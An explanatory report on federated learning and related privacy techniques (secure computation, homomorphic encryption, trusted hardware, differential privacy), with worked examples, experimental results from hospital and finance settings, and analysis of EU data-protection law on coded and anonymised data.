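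Some hospitals get worse predictions from a shared model than from their own. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, compared local and shared models at 21 Brazilian hospitals with 17,022 patients. Sharing raised the AUC by an average of 0.002 to 0.060, depending on the type of model, but one hospital's AUC fell by 0.088. The clear gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients, and at most hospitals the gain was too uncertain to rule out no improvement. The smallest hospital gained 0.368, but that figure depends on about 17 people, the fifth of its 86 patients whom the researchers set aside for testing.

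These results put large hospitals in much the same position as the large bank in the earlier fraud example. Cao and colleagues note that the hospitals with the most patients contribute most to a shared model and benefit least from it. A large hospital may therefore decline to join even if the law allows it to and it isn't afraid of losing patients.

All of these experiments added patients, whereas the bank and the retailer want to add columns about the same customers. The hospital results are little guide to how much those extra columns would help. The retailer in Yang's toy example needs the bank's data, but a bank that already predicts defaults well from salaries and repayments might gain little from browsing histories.

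### Incompatible formats and poor labels

Some of the loss would remain even if the law allowed all sharing. Two hospitals may record the same blood test under different codes or in different units, and someone has to match them before a model can learn from both. Burkhart and colleagues trained their models on records from three systems that experts had already converted to a common format. Automatic matching is possible, but they write that it can work substantially worse. Many published gains therefore depend on both combining and cleaning the data, and a change in the law would only permit combining it.

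The work of making records compatible may be one reason why so few projects reach patients. In *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*, Süwer, Klemm and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 612 health studies that trained models across separate data sets. Only 5.2% of the studies involved use in practice. They list compatible records first among the requirements for such projects, ahead of privacy and security, though they have an interest in this view because they built software to convert records. The software converted two very different American data sets to one format without rejecting a record, but both were public research collections. A trial at ten hospitals in nine countries is planned.

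The 20 institutions in EXAM gained a lot without carefully harmonising their data. The researchers chose inputs that most hospitals record in similar ways, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and avoided doctors' impressions. A project that needs free-text notes or unusual tests may not have that option.

A common format also cannot correct wrong labels, the answers a model learns from. In the glioblastoma study, one site had supplied faulty tumour outlines. The shared model still worked because the other sites outweighed that one, but the researchers noticed the problem only when they examined the site's unusually low scores. EXAM had a subtler fault. It learned from the oxygen that patients received, and early in the pandemic many doctors gave high-flow oxygen as a precaution. If hospitals share such a habit, pooling their records repeats the error on a larger scale.

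Sometimes the records contain too little information about the outcome. Süwer and colleagues divided a public data set among simulated clinics and tested their system by predicting which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Even a model trained on pooled data from 50 of these clinics had an AUC of only 0.613 at clinics outside its training data.

None of these studies separates the loss caused by law or rivalry from the loss caused by formats and labels. To do so, researchers would have to train one model on raw pooled records and another on the same records after cleaning, then compare both with local models. Cleaning might also improve the local models, in which case part of the loss that seems to come from silos would come from bad records.

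### Models that need fewer examples

Pooling data is less useful if a model can learn a task from a few local cases. Burkhart and colleagues' models first learned to predict the next event in a patient's record, as a language model predicts the next word, and then learned 12 specific tasks. When the researchers moved such a model to another health system, its AUC fell by 0.025 on average, compared with 0.079 for a conventional method. For a system with very little data, a model trained at the other two systems generally worked better than one trained locally.

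A small hospital could therefore use a model trained elsewhere instead of pooling its records. Someone still has to train that model on a large dataset, and there may be no such dataset for a rare disease. But fewer organisations would need to combine data than the 2019 argument implies.

For some tasks, local data may be enough. *A Small Dataset May Go a Long Way* (2025) predicts how long operations will take, so that a hospital can plan its operating rooms. It concludes that even small hospitals can collect enough data to beat manual estimates, although the study took place at a large university hospital in Munich.

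General-purpose language models might further reduce the need to pool data. They have already been trained on a great deal of published medicine, and they could help to match one hospital's codes with another's. It is unclear how much they reduce the need, because the hospital experiments described here did not test them against a shared specialised model. They also cannot supply facts that exist only in someone else's records. For example, a language model may be able to describe how card fraud usually works, but it cannot identify the account that received stolen money this morning unless the bank that recorded the payment shares that information.

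Hospitals also need outside data to test whether a model works. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of the studies it covered had tested their models on outside data, and that accuracy was typically lower there than on the original data. A hospital that trains its own model, or buys one that needs no training, cannot measure that drop without access to other hospitals' patient data.

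## How can organisations train a model together without handing over their data?

Organisations can train a model together by sending the model to the data. In federated learning, the solution Yang and colleagues proposed, each organisation trains a copy on its own records and sends the trained copy to a central server, which combines the copies. The combined model can be nearly as good as one trained on pooled data, but it may be much worse when the organisations' records differ greatly. The trained copies can also reveal some of the records, so organisations with sensitive data often need encryption, random noise or special hardware as well.

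### Hospitals with the same kinds of data

In horizontal federated learning, the participants hold the same kinds of data on different people, as hospitals do when each has scans of its own patients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced the standard method, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to train models on what people typed and photographed on their phones. The method also works for hospitals, which are fewer than phones, hold more data each and can take part in every round of training.

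A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts to reduce the model's errors. In federated averaging, training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records for a few passes, which changes the parameters.
3. Each hospital sends its new parameters to the server and keeps its records.
4. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to hospitals with more records.
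5. The average becomes the starting model for the next round, and the rounds continue until the model stops improving.

The formula for the average is

w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

where w_k is the value that hospital k returns for a parameter, n_k is its number of records and n is the total number of records. Suppose three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records return 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50. The server then computes

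w = 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.44

A simple average would have been about 0.37. The server repeats this for every parameter, of which there may be millions.

The hospitals must start each round from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own set of 600 images. The average of the two models worked badly when they had started from different random values, but it was better than either model when they had started from the same values.

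If every hospital took only one small step per round, using all its records, the average would be exactly the step that training on pooled records would take. But the hospitals would have to exchange the model very many times. McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 by letting each participant take many steps before averaging, though the result may then differ from that of pooled training.

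### Why different records make the shared model worse

Yang and colleagues require a federated model's accuracy (V_FED) to be within a small margin δ of the accuracy of a model trained on the pooled data (V_SUM), that is, |V_FED − V_SUM| < δ. This condition is hard to meet when hospitals have different kinds of patients, because training at each hospital moves the model's parameters towards values that suit its own patients.

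A model with a single parameter w shows how this happens. Two hospitals have the same number of records. The model's error is w² at the first hospital, which is lowest at w = 0, and 3(w − 1)² at the second, which is lowest at w = 1. Training on pooled records would minimise the sum of the two errors, giving w = 0.75 and a total error of 0.75. If each hospital instead minimises its own error, they return 0 and 1, which average to 0.5, and the total error is 1. More rounds do not help, since each hospital goes back to its own best value every time. If both hospitals had the same best value, the average would be right however long they trained.

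In recent measurements, federated training ranged from losing almost no accuracy compared with pooled training to failing completely. *Med-MMFL* (Chhetri, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on five medical tasks, with six ways of combining the participants' models and several ways of dividing the data among three or five participants. Each row below uses its own measure of accuracy, and higher is better.

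| Task | Pooled data | Best federated result | Worst federated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours | 84.9 | 84.1 | 74.8 |
| Identifying findings on chest X-rays | 92.4 | 84.8 | 71.2 |
| Matching X-rays to heart and blood tests | 41.4 | 38.1 | 9.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions about tissue images | 87.1 | 87.9 | 84.4 |
| Questions about a patient's records and X-rays | 52.4 | 51.6 | 46.0 |

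If the participants accept a loss of up to one point compared with pooling their data, federated learning's best results are within that limit on three of the five tasks, and its worst results are outside it on all five. The best results somewhat overstate how well federated learning performs, because each is the highest of many. When Chhetri and colleagues divided the brain scans by the five centres that had supplied them, as a real project would, the best method scored 82.4, which was 2.5 points below pooling.

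Losses are similar on tables of figures, which are closer to what a bank holds. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) divides several small data sets among five participants whose mixes of outcomes differ moderately. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.9% on German credit records and from 85.1% to 74.8% on sonar signals, but only from 94.7% to 93.8% on radar signals.

Federated averaging can fail where pooling data would help most. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports results for models that predict how engines wear out. When four participants had similar engines, the typical error was 15.02 if each trained alone, 14.02 with pooled data and 14.16 with federated averaging. Averaging thus achieved about 86% of the improvement that pooling did. When the engines came from two structurally different data sets, pooling would have cut the error from 17.92 to 13.77,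 about four times the improvement it gave with similar engines, but the same averaging method failed. Differences between hospitals' records likewise make them more valuable to combine but harder to learn from without pooling.

In *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity*, Taiwo, Nişan and colleagues (2026) divided images of malicious software among 50 simulated participants and trained a model to recognise which family each program belonged to. They repeated this with increasingly large differences between the participants' data. On one data set, accuracy was 99% when every participant had the same mix of families, 97% with mild differences, 84% with larger ones and 48% when participants held mostly one or two families each. With this last split, the model did no better than guessing on two other data sets.

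Only five of the 50 participants took part in each round, so successive rounds pulled the model in different directions. Including all 50 raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, but did not help in the most extreme case. In that case, as in the one-parameter example, training longer between averages lowered accuracy, from 52% with five local passes to 31% with eleven, though results varied a lot between runs.

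Several remedies reduce the loss. FedProx, one of the methods that Chhetri and colleagues tested, penalises a participant's model for moving far from the shared one. It came first in 7 of the 16 settings in which they made participants' data uneven, and in none of the others. Taiwo and colleagues chose groups of participants that together held many malware families, which in one setting raised accuracy from 74% to 93%. But the server then has to know how many examples of each family every participant holds, which for hospitals would mean a count of patients by diagnosis. A hospital can also adjust the finished model to its own patients by training it a little longer on local records.

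Most of these experiments split one data set artificially. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that most commonly used data sets were not made for federated learning, and that the way researchers split them affects how fast and how well the model learns. To measure how much performance they lose by keeping their records apart, a group of hospitals would have to pool at least some of them, which is what they wanted to avoid. But they can check whether the shared model beats each hospital's own, which may be all they need to know before joining.

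### A bank and a retailer with the same customers

The bank and the retailer hold different columns of data about the same people, so they cannot average their models. They need vertical federated learning, in which each firm trains the part of a model that uses its own columns.

A bank and a retailer that want to train a model together first find the customers they share, using a technique called private set intersection. In a common version, a public rule turns each customer's email address into a number x. The bank raises its customers' numbers to a secret power a, and the retailer raises its own to a secret power b. Both keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, which makes the powers practically impossible to undo. The firms then swap lists, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. A shared customer appears on both lists as x^(ab), because the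 order of the powers does not matter.

For example, if the prime is 23, x = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, the bank calculates 5³ = 125 and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 10. The retailer then calculates 10⁴ = 10,000, which leaves a remainder of 18. In the other direction, the retailer calculates 5⁴ = 625 and sends the remainder, 4. The bank then calculates 4³ = 64, which also leaves 18. Real systems use far larger numbers or a related method based on elliptic curves.

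The firms learn nothing about customers they do not share except how many there are. But the bank learns which of its customers shop at the retailer. *Bifrost* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide this too. Each firm receives a random-looking half of the combined table and learns only how many customers match. The firms can then train on the two halves with secure multi-party computation. An earlier method of this kind took 54 hours and sent 774 GB of messages to match tables of 100 GB over a long-distance connection. In tests on tables of various sizes, *Bifrost* was 2.5 to 22 times faster and sent 84% to 89% less data.

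Next comes training. In the simplest case, a linear model, the bank multiplies its columns for a customer by its parameters and adds up the results to get a partial score, u_bank. The retailer does the same to get u_shop. The prediction is the sum of the two, and its error is

d = u_bank + u_shop − y

where y is what the customer actually bought, which only the retailer knows. To improve a parameter, a firm multiplies each customer's error by that customer's value in the matching column and adds up the results. The bank can therefore correct its half of the model without seeing the retailer's columns, as long as it can use the errors. The errors themselves would tell it something about purchases, so the firms exchange them in encrypted form. Yang and colleagues do this with the help of a neutral coordinator:

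1. The coordinator creates two keys. It gives both firms the public key, which encrypts, and keeps the private key, which decrypts.
2. The bank encrypts its partial scores and sends them to the retailer. The retailer adds u_shop − y to each one without decrypting it and sends back the encrypted errors.
3. Each firm uses the encrypted errors and its own columns to calculate encrypted corrections to its parameters. It adds a secret random number to each correction and sends the results to the coordinator.
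4. The coordinator decrypts these numbers and returns them. Each firm subtracts its random numbers and updates its own parameters.

The coordinator sees only corrections disguised by the random numbers. For a linear model, each firm receives exactly the corrections it would have received from pooled data, so in theory the model loses no accuracy. But the coordinator must not collude with either firm. If it gave the retailer the private key, the retailer could decrypt the bank's partial scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that a public authority or a sealed area of a processor could act as the coordinator.

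After training, each firm holds half the model, so the two must cooperate whenever they use it. The bank must supply a partial score for every customer whose purchases the retailer wants to predict, and it could shut the model down by refusing. Yang and colleagues write that this step does not leak information, but that depends on who receives the total. If the retailer does, it can subtract its own partial score, u_shop, and learn the bank's, u_bank. If the bank contributes only one column, salary, then u_bank is the customer's salary multiplied by a constant, and the retailer could work out everyone's salary from one customer's.

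The firms also have to exchange messages constantly, and according to *Networked Information Aggregation for Binary Classification* (2026), communication remains a dominant practical limit on vertical federated learning. In Yang and colleagues' method, the amount of data sent at each step grows with the number of customers the firms have in common. Models built from decision trees have the same problem, because the firms have to coordinate repeatedly over how to split the customers into groups.

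### What updates and finished models can reveal

An organisation that keeps its records on its own systems can still reveal some of their contents through the model updates it shares. In 2016, McMahan and colleagues gave the example of a phone that trains a model on its owner's messages. If the model has a separate parameter for each word, only the parameters for words the owner typed will change, so anyone who reads the update learns which words those were. The researchers expected updates from larger models to be harder to interpret, but accepted that attacks were possible.

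Attackers can sometimes recover whole training examples from the updates they receive. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) showed that a server that followed the rules and only looked at what it received could reconstruct 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128, and their labels. A server that tampered with the model recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred. These results apply to updates from a single training step and to models whose first layer connects every input to every unit.

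Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They tested the more common kind of attack, which guesses an image and keeps adjusting it until it would produce the same update. They found reconstruction "improbable" against modern image models in realistic set-ups, even when the update came from a single image. Most of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software. Their conclusion does not cover servers that tamper with the model or attackers who already know what the participants' data typically looks like.

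Both findings can be right, because modern image models seldom begin with the kind of layer that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack requires. Neural networks for tables of figures often do, and the same attack recovered a complete batch of 64 table rows. Valadi and colleagues studied only images and leave open whether their conclusion holds for other data, so it is less reassuring for a bank than for a radiology department. Federated averaging gives both some protection, because each normally sends the combined result of many training steps. Even so, Valadi and colleagues report that two Swedish health-care providers did not extend a joint project on heart failure after the country's privacy regulator concluded that their model's parameters might expose patient data.

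The finished model can also leak information about its training data, however carefully the participants trained it. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions about examples they were trained on, and the attacker can look for this difference. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained only on the records of anal cancer patients, anyone whose record was used had anal cancer. Models can also memorise parts of their training data. A European Union (2025) report on federated learning, written by staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data-protection agency, warns against assuming that either the updates or the finished model are anonymous. According to the report, reconstructing records from updates is difficult and works for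 only a fraction of records, so the risk has to be assessed case by case.

### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result while each learns only that result and its own input. The three hospitals can use it to add up their contributions to the average (0.02, 0.12 and 0.30) without showing them to the server or to one another.

The hospitals write their contributions as 2, 12 and 30 hundredths. Each hospital splits its number into three shares. It picks two at random from 0 to 99 and chooses the third so that the last two digits of the three shares' sum equal its number. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two hospitals.

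| | Hospital 1 holds | Hospital 2 holds | Hospital 3 holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of hospital 1's number (2) | 71 | 58 | 73 |
| Shares of hospital 2's number (12) | 35 | 90 | 87 |
| Shares of hospital 3's number (30) | 64 | 19 | 47 |
| Last two digits of the sum | 70 | 67 | 07 |

Each hospital adds up the shares it holds and announces the last two digits of the total. The three announced numbers, 70, 67 and 7, add up to 144, whose last two digits give the right answer, 0.44. No hospital has seen another's number. Hospital 1, for example, received only the random numbers 35 and 64.

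The method hides each hospital's number, but other hospitals may be able to work it out from the total. If hospitals 1 and 2 work together, they can subtract their own numbers, 2 and 12, from the total of 44 and learn that hospital 3 contributed 30. With only two hospitals, each could always work out the other's number alone, so a secret sum is useful only for three or more. The method also works only if everyone follows the procedure, because a hospital can spoil the total by entering a false number.

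Federated averaging only needs the server to compute sums, which takes little work. Multiplications take much more, because the parties have to exchange messages to carry them out, and training a neural network requires an enormous number of them. In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), Jin, Rachuri and colleagues at Visa call it "computationally prohibitive" to train a deep network entirely in this way. One of their examples is a bank and a card company that want to detect fraud together.

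In one design, each firm runs its own part of the model in the ordinary way, and three servers use secure multi-party computation only for the part that joins the firms' results. This made it possible to train ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network for which fully secret training had not been feasible. The tests used standard sets of small photographs and handwritten characters, so the design's performance on payment data is unknown. The design keeps the firms' data secret if different organisations run the three servers, all three follow the procedure and no two of them pool what they see.

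### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets organisations calculate with data while it stays encrypted. In a simplified example, if a firm writes 3 as 2³ and 4 as 2⁴, anyone can multiply the two to get 2⁷, which stands for 3 + 4, so multiplying the coded numbers adds the original ones. Real schemes work in a similar way but mix in random numbers so that only someone with the private key can read the result.

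The retailer relied on this when it added its own figures to the bank's encrypted scores. Hospitals can also use it to encrypt their updates, so that the server adds them up without being able to read them. The technique hides data from whoever does the calculation, but anyone with the private key can decrypt the data they obtain. If the hospitals all share one private key, a hospital that intercepts another's update can read it.

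Encrypting a model's parameters makes them much bigger. In Paillier encryption, a widely used scheme that supports addition, a number encrypted with a 2,048-bit key takes up 4,096 bits, while an ordinary parameter takes up 32. The message becomes 128 times as long, although engineers can shorten it by packing many parameters into one encrypted number. Other schemes also support multiplication but are slower. Functions that are neither sums nor products have to be approximated, which, as Yang and colleagues note, reduces accuracy somewhat.

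### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read its contents. The hospitals agree on a training program. The processor then produces a signed statement that it is running exactly this program, and the hospitals check the signature before they send their encrypted records. The processor decrypts the records only inside the sealed area, trains the model and releases the result.

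Inside the sealed area, the program works on unencrypted numbers, so it runs far faster than it would under homomorphic encryption. The hospitals can also train on their combined records, which avoids the losses of federated averaging. The records do leave the hospitals, but only in encrypted form. Hospitals that don't want this can keep their records on site and use the sealed area only to average their model updates.

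Participants have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's protections, which researchers have broken repeatedly. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a dishonest data-centre operator would have but an outside hacker usually would not.

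### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change what a computation reveals. It does so by adding random noise. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ only in one person's record. A computation M has ε-differential privacy if, for every set of possible results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so including someone's record can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. A result with a 10% chance without the person's record has at most a 27% chance with it. Many practical systems use a slightly weaker definition, which allows a tiny probability that the limit fails.

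The definition also limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient's record was in the training data. After seeing a model trained with ε = 1, the attacker can be at most 73% sure. An attacker who started at 1% can become at most 2.7% sure. These limits hold whatever else the attacker knows and however much computing power they have.

Differential privacy does not stop anyone from drawing conclusions about groups. If the model shows that smokers have worse outcomes after an operation, an insurer can apply this to a smoker whose record was never in the data. The protection is also weaker than it looks if the designers apply it to each record instead of each person. For a patient with five scans, an ε of 1 per scan can add up to 5, which would allow the patient's data to change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e⁵, or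 about 148.

Adding noise makes results less accurate, especially for small data sets. Suppose a hospital publishes the share of its patients who had complications. With 100 patients, one person can change this share by one percentage point, so at ε = 1 the hospital typically has to add about one point of noise. With 10,000 patients, about 0.01 points is enough. Small hospitals, which have the most to gain from a shared model, would therefore lose the most accuracy by adding noise to their own updates.

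Repeated releases require more noise. By the simplest accounting, a project with a total ε of 1 over 100 rounds can use only 0.01 per round, which requires 100 times as much noise in each round as a single release with an ε of 1. More careful accounting considerably reduces the extra noise but does not eliminate it.

The amount of noise also depends on who adds it. If ten hospitals each add enough to protect their own updates from the server, the total contains about three times as much noise as is needed to protect the sum (√10 ≈ 3.2). If they first add up their updates secretly, they need to add noise only once. Jin and colleagues do this by having their three servers generate the noise jointly, so that no single server knows the noise or can subtract it.

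### Synthetic data

A hospital could avoid joint training by publishing synthetic data, artificial records generated by a model trained on the real ones. Other hospitals could then use these records with any software and without further contact. But the model can memorise real patients, and only a method such as differential privacy, which adds noise, puts a mathematical limit on that. The noise tends to blur rare cases, so synthetic data suits a common illness better than a rare tumour. The bank and the retailer would gain little from synthetic data, because separate sets of artificial customers do not show how a real person's salary relates to her purchases. To create a joint set, they would first have to link their records.

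### Which techniques to combine

In a guest post for the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), Britain's data-protection regulator advises organisations to combine federated learning with other techniques if their risk assessment shows that using it alone could expose people's data. The right combination depends on who might learn personal information and what they might learn it from.

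Three or more hospitals can keep the server from reading their individual updates by adding them up with secure multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption, or inside a trusted execution environment. These methods don't protect patients from someone who studies the finished model. That requires differential privacy, which adds noise. Jin and colleagues call the first kind of protection input privacy and the second output privacy, and a project with sensitive records usually needs both. Two hospitals can't hide their updates from each other by adding them up, because each can subtract its own update from the total, so they depend more on noise.

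The bank and the retailer need private set intersection to match customers and encryption to train. If the bank does not want the retailer to know which customers they share, they can use a method like *Bifrost* and train on the hidden table. To keep the retailer from working out the bank's partial scores later, the coordinator could return only a yes or no for each customer, or add noise to the total. Either would make the prediction less useful.

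Hiding each participant's update from the server makes it harder to protect the shared model. A dishonest or careless participant can damage the model by training it on false data, and the European Union report recommends looking for unusual updates. A server that can read only the sum of the updates cannot do this. Hospitals that hide their updates need another check, such as a proof that each update stays within agreed limits, and this requires more computation.

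The table compares the techniques.

| Technique | What it hides | From whom | Main cost | What participants have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal federated learning | Raw records | The server and other participants | Accuracy, if records differ | That nobody can reconstruct records from updates |
| Vertical federated learning with encryption | Each firm's columns | The other firm | Constant communication, even after training | A coordinator that does not side with either firm |
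| Private set intersection | Customers the firms do not share | The other firm | Time and data traffic for long lists | That both firms enter their real lists |
| Secure multi-party computation | Inputs and intermediate results | The other parties | Communication, especially for multiplication | That too few parties work together to break it |
| Homomorphic encryption | Data during calculation | Whoever does the calculation | Much longer messages and slower computing | The holder of the private key |
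| Trusted execution environment | Data during calculation | The machine's owner | Special hardware | The chip's manufacturer and the strength of the seal |
| Differential privacy | Whether any one person's record was used | Anyone who sees the result | Accuracy, especially with few records | Whoever adds the noise |
| Synthetic data | The real records | Anyone who receives the artificial ones | Lost detail, especially on rare cases | That the generating model has not memorised people |

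## Does privacy computing satisfy the GDPR?

The GDPR still applies to projects that use privacy computing, because training a model on personal data is processing even if the data never moves. But privacy computing can make a project easier to justify, and what leaves each organisation is sometimes anonymous information, which the GDPR does not cover. The fourth step of the 2019 argument, that keeping raw records in place satisfies the law, is therefore only partly right.

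### Training on local records is still processing

A hospital that trains a model on its own patients' scans needs a lawful basis, an exception under Article 9, and a purpose compatible with treatment or that counts as research. The joint report on federated learning by Spain's data-protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says that decentralised training does not exempt anyone from these requirements. It also says that federated learning does not change how much personal data each participant trains on.

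The bank is in the same position. If it uses salary records to train its half of a model that predicts a shop's sales, encryption does not change that purpose, which is as remote from running a current account as it was when the bank planned to send the records over.

Safeguards count in the GDPR's balancing tests. The joint report predicts that federated learning will help a project show in its impact assessment that the processing is proportionate. Under the EDPB's draft Guidelines 01/2025 on pseudonymisation, replacing names with codes can make it easier to rely on legitimate interest and to show that a new purpose is compatible with the old one. *Less permission, more math* (Rijo, 2026) reports that IAB Europe, an advertising trade association, has asked regulators to go further and count privacy technology in legitimate-interest tests and as a reason to reduce fines.

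How much privacy computing helps depends on what people could object to. A patient who fears the theft of a central collection of scans has less to fear if none exists. A customer who doesn't want a shop to know what she can afford gains less, because the shop may still be able to estimate it from the joint model.

### Coded comments from a failed bank

Whether the GDPR also covers the data an organisation sends out depends largely on a dispute that followed the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of the bank and arranged its sale. The SRB asked the consulting firm Deloitte whether shareholders and creditors would have done better in an ordinary insolvency. In 2018 it invited the shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation.

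People registered with proof of identity and later commented through an online form, which gave each comment a random 33-digit code. The SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people. After removing duplicates and sorting the rest by theme, it sent Deloitte the 1,104 that concerned Deloitte's valuation. Deloitte got the codes but no names, and only the SRB could link a code to a name.

The SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, received five complaints about this and found that the SRB should have told people about Deloitte. The SRB argued that the comments were not personal data once Deloitte had them. In 2023 the EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision because the EDPS had not checked whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

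The EDPS appealed with the EDPB's support, while the European Commission backed the SRB. In its oral pleading, the EDPS (2025) said that separating the two organisations' perspectives was "wholly artificial and not objective", because the SRB still held the identifying information and both were working towards the same purpose. The EDPB warned that organisations could otherwise share, publish and export coded data without restriction.

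The Court of Justice ruled on 4 September 2025, in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), that coded data is not always personal data for everyone. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that it could not undo the coding or identify the people who wrote them in some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information.

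The SRB had still broken the rules on notice. People need to know who may receive their data when they decide whether to hand it over. The Court therefore judged the duty to inform them from the SRB's perspective at the moment of collection, regardless of what Deloitte could later do with the comments.

The EDPS thus won the appeal, although the Court rejected its argument about coded data. The Court did not decide whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte. It sent the rest of the case back to the General Court, where the parties withdrew it in December 2025, as LaCasse reports in *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court*. An EDPS official told LaCasse that the judgment remained "fully valid and binding". The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but its definition of personal data is essentially the same as the GDPR's.

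Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, derives four conditions under which coded data is not personal data for the recipient:

- the sender's safeguards prevent anyone from linking the data to a person;
- the recipient cannot remove those safeguards;
- the recipient cannot identify people by other means;
- the recipient does not pass the data to someone who can.

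A hospital in Stockholm that receives coded scans from Munich might meet all four. The retailer would probably fail the third if the bank sent it coded account records. A record of a €63.20 card payment to the shop at 14:07 on 3 May would match one sale in the retailer's books, and the retailer could then read that customer's salary in the account records.

### The draft guidelines on anonymisation

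The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July 2026 and open to comment until 30 October, turn the judgment into a procedure. An organisation asks whether the data relates to a person and whether anyone relevant could identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used. Relevant parties can include hackers and dishonest employees as well as the intended recipient. The chance of identification must be insignificant, but it need not be zero.

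The draft then sets three technical criteria. Data that meets all of them is anonymous, and data that fails one needs further analysis.

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no combination of values that is unique to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record with information about the same person from elsewhere.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person.

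The last criterion matters most for AI, since models are built to draw conclusions. A conclusion about a person counts against the data's anonymity only if it depends on that person's records. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from an anonymised data set that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay loans, and applies this to a new applicant. This does not make the data set personal, because the applicant's records were never in it.

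If the reasoning is too opaque to trace, the EDPB suggests producing the data twice, with and without one person's records, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison. In the earlier example, an attacker who began 50% sure that someone's record was in the data could become at most 73% sure at ε = 1, and a regulator might not consider that increase insignificant. At ε = 0.1, the attacker could become at most 52.5% sure.

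According to the EDPB, encryption can support anonymity by limiting who can read the data, but it is reversible by design, so an organisation must consider who could decrypt the data, including by breaking the encryption. A contract that forbids identification does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical measures. The EDPB also advises against relying on a recipient's lack of motive to identify people. Anonymising personal data is itself processing, so it needs a lawful basis.

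The draft treats processors differently from independent recipients. If a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on its behalf, the records are personal data for the agency too, even if the agency could never identify anyone. If a hospital gives coded extracts to a research institute that decides for itself what to study, whether the extracts are personal data for the institute depends on whether the institute itself could identify the patients. A partner that only follows instructions may therefore have more duties under the GDPR than one that decides for itself how to use the data. The EDPB reasons that controllers could otherwise escape the law by outsourcing.

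Business lawyers dislike this part. Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom* says the draft is less helpful on processors and demands more evidence from organisations that rely on a legal prohibition or on a recipient's lack of interest. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* considers the approach cautious but more structured and practical than before. *Context Is Not a Loophole* argues that if anonymisation becomes too unattractive, organisations will keep using personal data under "heavier, messier, and more opaque compliance structures".

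Those who want a broad definition of personal data worry about the opposite error. *When data relate to us*, a commentary on the judgment by the digital-rights network EDRi, points out that the SRB's comments were unusual because the SRB had grouped and coded them so that nobody could single out an author within a theme. Few hospital or bank records are grouped and coded in this way.

Genetic data is even harder to anonymise. Chatzitheodorou notes in *It's all 'relative'* that even if a hospital keeps a data set away from patients' relatives, someone could still use the relatives' genetic information to identify a patient.

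The EDPB's separate guidelines on pseudonymisation are also unfinished. The January 2025 draft came out before the judgment and is stricter. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025), the draft treats coded data as still personal if someone could use additional information to link it to a person. *A critical assessment of the EDPB 01/2025 guidelines on pseudonymisation* found internal inconsistencies that make the draft hard to follow. LaCasse reports that the authorities are revising the guidelines to reflect the judgment. Until they finish, a hospital's lawyers have one draft that follows the Court and an older one that partly conflicts with it.

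### When a trained model is anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model qualifies as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model itself, or obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment covers everyone who might get hold of the model, including people who were never meant to have it.

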